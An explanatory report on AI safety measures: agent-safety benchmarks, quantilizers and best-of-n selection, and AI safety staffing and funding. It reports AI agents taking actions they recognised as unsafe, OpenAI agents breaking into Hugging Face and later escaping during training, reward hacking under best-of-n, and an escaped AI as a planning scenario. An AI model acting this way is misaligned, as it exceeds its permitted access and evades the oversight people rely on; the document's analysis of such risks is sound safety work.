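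The results are more mixed for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, compares four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models. In one test, R-Judge, models judge whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Their accuracy, counting safe and unsafe records equally, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a knowledge test. But on R-Judge's usual measure, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

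Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model can look safe by being bad at the task. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three of the tests, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score, although on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. A developer that chose a model by its AgentHarm score might find that a more competent next version completed more of the harmful tasks.

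Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample of models can mislead. The correlation between ability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, but only −0.16 across 40. The negative correlations in the safetywashing study came from at most 26 models, so they are weak evidence that behaviour generally gets worse as ability grows.

The LessWrong commenter hoped that a failed moral model would at least be concrete evidence of how hard alignment is. Delphi's failures were concrete, but many of them came from ignorance, which larger models have less of. Failures by models that know an action is wrong are more worrying. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 tests, notes that in several of them, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. A better model of moral judgement would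 not fix this unless something made the agent follow it.

### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

A maximiser is a system that always picks the action with the highest expected score. This is dangerous if the score leaves out something people care about. A system told to make money on the stock market, for example, might do so even if that causes a crash. When a score is imperfect, the highest-scoring action is often one that exploits the flaw, and the more actions the system considers, the more likely it is to find such an action.

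A satisficer takes the first action whose score passes a threshold. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s to describe how people make decisions. A satisficer has less reason to look for extreme plans, but it is safe only if ordinary actions can reach the threshold. OpenAI's agents were stuck on unsolved tasks before they attacked Hugging Face, and a satisficer given the same tasks might also have found that cheating was the only way to reach the threshold. A satisficer could also build a maximiser to do the work, since that is one way to get a good enough result.

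Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise alternative called the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It needs a trusted distribution, a list of possible actions with a probability for each, based for instance on what people do in the same situation. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q (the best 1% if q is 0.01), and draws one at random according to the trusted probabilities.

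The random draw limits the harm. Let P(a) be the trusted probability of action a. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to one. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If each action does some amount of harm h(a), which is never negative, then

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a)h(a)

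The sum is the expected harm from imitating the trusted distribution. If that distribution has a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most 1%. It reaches this limit only when every disastrous action is among the best-scoring 1%. The table assumes 10,000 equally likely actions, with the highest-scoring one a disaster.

| System | Actions it chooses from | Chance of disaster | Average rank of its choice |
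|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 10,000 | 0.01% | About 5,000th |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | About 500th |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100 | 1% | About 50th |
| Maximiser | 1 | 100% | 1st |

The quantilizer with q = 0.01 is much better than an imitator at finding high-scoring actions, and a hundred times less likely than the maximiser to cause the disaster. The user doesn't need to know which action is dangerous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains a rotten one. A random pick is probably fine, but a careful search for a misleading quality might select the bad apple. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

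### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If 1 in 50 of the actions in that distribution is disastrous, the upper limit on the chance of disaster for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is 200%, which rules nothing out. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and nobody has a good general answer. Human behaviour is a natural choice for familiar tasks, but people have never run a company with a million fast copies of themselves, so there are no records of them doing it safely.

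A language model trained on ordinary text could supply the distribution, since it has learned what people tend to write. But before any safety training, the model that Tice and colleagues trained this way chose the harmful option out of two 45% of the time. The model was small, and most of the harmful actions were far from disasters. Still, if a developer counted them as the harm to avoid, the limit would be useless for any q below 0.45. Safety training would improve the distribution, but most of the protection would then come from the training.

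Risks also add up over repeated choices. A 1% chance of disaster per choice becomes a 63% chance after 100 independent choices (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To keep the total risk below 1%, each choice would have to be about as safe as the trusted distribution. In this example, that means setting q to 1 and giving up the search for better actions. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in one task, and OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once in July.

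The problem is worse when harm takes several steps. Suppose a theft requires three actions, each of which a person takes one time in 100. If these are independent, a person takes all three only once in a million times. But if each action alone makes up the best-scoring 1% at its step, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all three every time, even though it stays within its limit at each step.

Choosing a whole plan at once restores the guarantee, because a one-in-a-million plan then has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being chosen. But the developer would need a trusted distribution of complete plans, and would have to stop the system from reconsidering halfway through. Most long plans drawn from human behaviour would also be mediocre. The method therefore suits a few separate decisions with many human examples, such as choosing among treatment plans written by doctors, better than it suits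 an agent doing months of AI research.

### What current systems use

Training a quantilizer is difficult. Someone behind a related proposal for risk-averse AI calls this an open problem in comments on a newsletter by the research group Forethought. A few researchers have tried to design agents that don't aim to maximise any score.

Many developers use best-of-n sampling, which is closely related to quantilizing. A language model writes n answers, and a reward model, trained to predict what people would prefer, picks the best. A disastrous answer can be picked only if it is among the n candidates, so it is at most n times as likely to be picked as it is to appear when the model writes a single answer. Best-of-100 sampling therefore has the same 1% limit as the quantilizer in the example. It also has the same weaknesses, since the limit depends on how the model normally behaves and applies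 only to a single choice.

Best-of-n sampling can also reduce quality long before it causes a disaster. As n increases, the reward model scores more answers that it overrates, and one of these is more likely to be selected. Soft best-of-n reduces this effect by choosing at random among the candidates, with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). Raising β from near zero shifts the choice from nearly uniform to almost always the top-scoring answer.

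*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found, in a mathematical example with up to 80 candidates, that the right amount of softness in best-of-n selection reduced the damage from overrated candidates. The paper also gives a way to find the point where further selection starts to do harm, but its mathematical guarantee covers ordinary best-of-n, not the soft version. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) treats the reward model's scores more pessimistically without retraining the model.

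*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Soft selection raised this by about eight or nine percentage points, but a very soft setting lost most of the gain. The paper calls the benefit modest. No single value of β was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations, so a developer could not rely on one value everywhere.

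In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind does not expect satisficers or quantilizers to be worthwhile, because they make a system worse at everything it does, including harmless work. It is more positive about training models without rewarding them for distant results, which gives an agent less reason to prepare a trick whose benefit comes several steps later. The report cites a 2025 experiment in which this approach, combined with feedback on whether each step looked sensible, prevented such tricks in language-model agents.

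### How each idea could backfire

Neither idea is likely to create a new competitor or start a race. Capability spillover is a more realistic problem, especially with the written principles that replaced moral models. Feedback from a model is much cheaper than feedback from people, and developers can use the same method to make models better at programming or science. Soft best-of-n also improves ordinary products, because customers don't want answers that merely score well on a reward model. Developers therefore have a reason to adopt it, but only until more softness makes the product worse.

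The main danger of moral scores is false assurance. A regulator who accepted a high ETHICS score as proof of safety would mostly be rewarding companies for building larger models. Regulators would be less likely to make this mistake if they asked for results on how models behave and for each test's correlation with general ability, which Ren and colleagues recommend reporting for every new safety test. A model that understands moral judgement very well may also be better at working out what its supervisors want to see, so a high score could accompany more skilful deception.

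The quantilizer's formula can also give false assurance, because it looks precise but depends on a number that is hard to measure. To check that disasters have a one-in-10,000 chance in the trusted distribution, a developer would need tens of thousands of examples and a way to recognise every disaster among them. If the true chance is one in 1,000, the limit in the example rises from 1% to 10%. Developers should therefore use a quantilizer alongside isolation and monitoring, which still help when the estimate is wrong.

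Developers can also weaken the safeguard gradually. A company that finds q = 0.01 too restrictive might try 0.001, which raises the limit on the probability of disaster from 1% to 10%, and then 0.0001, which removes the limit. Each change would improve the agent's scores on ordinary tests, and a disaster might not happen for a long time. A company with a slower or less capable agent would also face the kind of competitive pressure that helped end Anthropic's promise to pause. An industry-wide minimum q would ease that pressure, but inspectors would have to examine both the distribution and how each agent chooses its actions.

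## Where the people and the money go

Charitable funding for AI safety may have tripled in 2026, but the number of people working on it seems to have grown much more slowly. In 2022, a LessWrong commenter wanted to know who was already doing this work and whether people without exceptional talent could help.

### How many people work on AI safety

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, up from 300 in 2022, according to the most detailed public count. Another 500 or so worked on governance, policy and advocacy, up from 100. The count's compiler found 115 organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many of their staff worked on safety.

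The count is too low in some places and too high in others. It included ten technical safety staff at a research centre in Berkeley, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. It included 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but one of them said perhaps a quarter worked on relevant topics. It also missed many Chinese groups and university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety.

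Only about 80 of the 500 people outside technical research were counted as working for advocacy groups. Dickens cites a separate estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that there are three governance researchers for every advocate.

AI companies don't publish the size of their safety teams, so the columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to estimate it. Glass.ai identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to her March 2026 column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The 2025 count found only 105 at the first three companies, including governance staff. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, since Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people who work on chatbots' effects on mental health.

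On these figures, about 3% of the companies' staff work on safety. Anthropic objected that the estimate of 119 safety staff at the company was much too low, because all its key teams work partly on safety. But the estimate of total employees may also be too low, since LinkedIn listed more than 26,000 people at three of the four companies that July.

Todd estimates in *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026) that thousands of people work full-time to reduce the danger, while more than 100,000 are speeding AI up. He doesn't explain how he got these figures. Anthropic and OpenAI are also shifting their hiring towards sales. Epoch AI found that sales-related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's vacancies and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

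### How much money there is

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much the main funders give. Manifund, itself a funding platform, updated the estimates on 1 November.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
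| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

The total for 2026 is probably too high. It includes some money twice, because one funder gave it to another. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its AI safety grants, Longview's figure comes from a web page it has since removed, and Macroscopic's includes money for animal welfare. Without those three funders, the total is about $1.3 billion, more than double what the remaining funders gave in 2025.

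More than half the money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They are the main donors to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz also paid for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. If the couple lost interest, many organisations would have to shrink. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it normally donates the shares to a malaria charity so that it doesn't profit from the policies it funds.

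Governments publish no comparable total. The UK AI Security Institute runs a £27 million fund for alignment research, to which companies and charities also contribute. An American programme, AI Forge, offers universities about $1.5 million per project. In the 2025 count, the British institute had 75 relevant staff, the European AI Office had 50, and the American testing centre, CAISI, had ten.

The money is also hard to divide among research, governance and advocacy. Manifund's grant database covers $3.5 billion, but AI software assigned most of its subject labels and some of the totals are guesses. Rethink Priorities roughly estimates that work to get safety ideas adopted receives less than a tenth as much money as research. By comparison, the industry-backed election committee Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025, equal to more than a fifth of that year's total in the table.

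The companies' own spending is far larger. Anthropic's commitments to computing infrastructure average about $52 billion a year over the next decade, or 28 times the total the funders in the table expected to give in 2026.

Even so, the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its main constraint is its own staff time, not money, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

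### Three searches for neglected work

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described four kinds of useful work in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*: alignment research, safety standards with outside monitoring, AI companies that succeed while being careful, and information security. He thought people worried about extinction were neglecting standards and information security.

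Karnofsky hoped that a few companies would adopt voluntary standards, that testers and auditors would build a profession around them, and that governments would then copy what worked. This has partly happened. California now requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of safety framework that Anthropic first wrote voluntarily.

Karnofsky's argument for careful companies has held up less well. He thought such a company would hardly speed up AI if it never released anything more advanced than its rivals' models. By 2026, Anthropic had a lead of several months, according to its chief executive. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president.

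Dickens spent three months on his 2025 review and admitted he had no background in policy. He looked only at advocacy and at how advanced AI might treat animals, so he can't show that advocacy is more neglected than, for example, computer security. His two main suggestions for reducing extinction risk were to talk to policymakers and to write legislation. He argued that building a research consensus on AI policy could take 10 to 20 years, which would probably be too late.

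Talking to policymakers has since become easier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI on a meeting in Washington in autumn 2026. Soares had arranged to see one member of Congress, and about six came in with urgent questions. This makes drafting legislation more important, because politicians who are already worried need bills to introduce.

Todd looked for measures that would help, or at least do little harm, under many different views about AI, and then for those among them that too few people are working on. He wants someone to work out the details of an international slowdown before governments are ready to agree to one. He also wants a plan for an AI that escapes onto the internet, since nobody could currently find all the computers it was using or quickly switch them off. He writes that only tens of people work on what happens after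 AGI, including how to treat AI systems that might have feelings.

Looking for measures that most people can accept excludes controversial ones that may be better. An immediate halt to AI development would fail Todd's test, but it could still be right if MIRI's view of the danger is correct.

### What 76 experts recommended

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts judged how well each measure would reduce four kinds of harm: disruption of critical services, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The percentages below run from the harm with the least agreement to the harm with the most.

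| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work | Law at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | The EU and California require incident reports; New York will from January 2027 |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% | The EU requires it; California makes large developers publish summaries |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% | No US federal law requires them; the EU's voluntary code asks for outside tests, with exceptions |
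| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% | California protects some AI company staff |
| Stopping at danger thresholds set by outsiders | 51–78% | Neither the EU nor the United States has such a law |

At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. They thought the main obstacle was getting companies or governments to adopt the measures.

The survey has serious limits as a guide to stop-gaps. It didn't cover losing control of an AI system, and only about six of the experts worked in industry. The results also rest on the assumption that the law requires each measure, companies carry it out well and competent regulators supervise it, so they are little help in judging a voluntary promise or an understaffed agency.

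In this survey, requiring developers to register large training runs in advance came last for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with about 46% agreement. Registration alone doesn't make any model safer, which may explain the low rating. But it could still help buy time, because a government that wanted to pause large training runs would first need to know about them.

### Four kinds of gap

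A safety measure can be missing for different reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| What is wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is working on it | Securing machines that print DNA in the laboratory | Someone to start a project, and a first grant |
| Too few people are working on it | Checking where exported AI chips end up | More inspectors |
| The work is done, but nobody has adopted it | Ready-made isolation methods that a company doesn't use in its tests | Pressure from staff, customers or lawmakers |
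| Someone has adopted it, but nobody enforces it | Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research | Outsiders with access, and penalties |

More research often can't solve problems of adoption or enforcement. OpenAI didn't monitor its agents' reasoning in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and in September it was slow to stop a training run after detecting an escape. A better monitoring method would not have prevented either mistake.

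Funders can't easily fill the first kind of gap by advertising for proposals. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff of Coefficient Giving write that many critical gaps attract no good applications. Funders therefore have to work out what work is missing and find someone to do it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among applications.

Enforcement can fail because of how a law is written. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026. The government could have stopped a training run only by proving an imminent risk in one particular court, and the order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have barred states from requiring incident reports or independent evaluations. Wiblin wants more investigative journalists, expert critics and objecting employees to hold companies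 to account, since they can act faster than a legislature.

### Why few workers don't prove that one more would help

People often argue that a neglected field is the best place for the next person. Suppose N people make progress worth A × ln N, where A measures how promising the field is. One more person then adds about A/N. With 80 advocates and 620 technical researchers, another advocate would add almost eight times as much as another researcher if the two fields are equally promising.

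If advocacy is only a tenth as promising, the researcher adds more than the advocate. If advocacy does more harm than good, A is negative and each new advocate makes things worse, however few there are. Habryka and the supporters of buying time disagreed about A, but counting staff gives only N.

An idea may have few people working on it because informed people have rejected it. Google DeepMind doesn't expect quantilizers to be worthwhile, for instance, so the small number of researchers building them is weak evidence of an opportunity. Other ideas need something a volunteer can't supply, such as access to a company's records or the legal power to inspect a warehouse. And when an organisation has several good applicants for a job, the one it hires adds only the difference between their work and what the next-best applicant would have done.

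Competition for small grants is stiff. Manifund reports that a $1 million funding round in 2026 drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 were funded. A fund for research on corrigibility (keeping AI systems willing to accept correction) funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

These numbers are consistent with Coefficient Giving's complaint about a shortage of people, because it is looking for founders and senior staff who can run large projects, while many applicants are looking for a first opportunity. Selection is also unreliable, so a single rejection is weak evidence about someone's ability. Some training fellowships receive thousands of applications and have little time for each, and many admit fewer people than they have room for.

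### What a newcomer can do

Todd thinks engineering and operations are quickly becoming the bottleneck in alignment research. Safety organisations also need managers, lawyers and people who can write clearly. None of these jobs requires a new theory of alignment. He thinks the shortage of government staff who understand the technology is especially pressing.

Higher pay at AI companies makes that shortage worse. Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that a new research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science. AI companies have hired several prominent outside experts. A competent person willing to stay at a regulator or an independent testing group may therefore be more useful than their talent alone would suggest.

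Someone who wants to try the work can get money fairly quickly. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, usually decides on small grants within five days. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 of these, averaging about $3,000, and 95 grants averaging about $59,000 to people changing careers.

Beginners should prefer work that is useful even when done only fairly well, and that someone else can check before it causes harm. Repairing a flaw in a widely used program that no one maintains meets both conditions, because another programmer can test the repair. So does comparing a company's published safety promises with what it later did. Drafting a law without help does not, since a badly written clause may stay in force for years.

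Of the measures on the 2022 list, protecting DNA suppliers and cloud companies probably has the most room for such people. Someone who wants to lobby can join an established group and learn from experienced colleagues before speaking to officials. Building moral models or satisficers takes machine-learning skill, and translating texts into Mandarin now takes very little human work.
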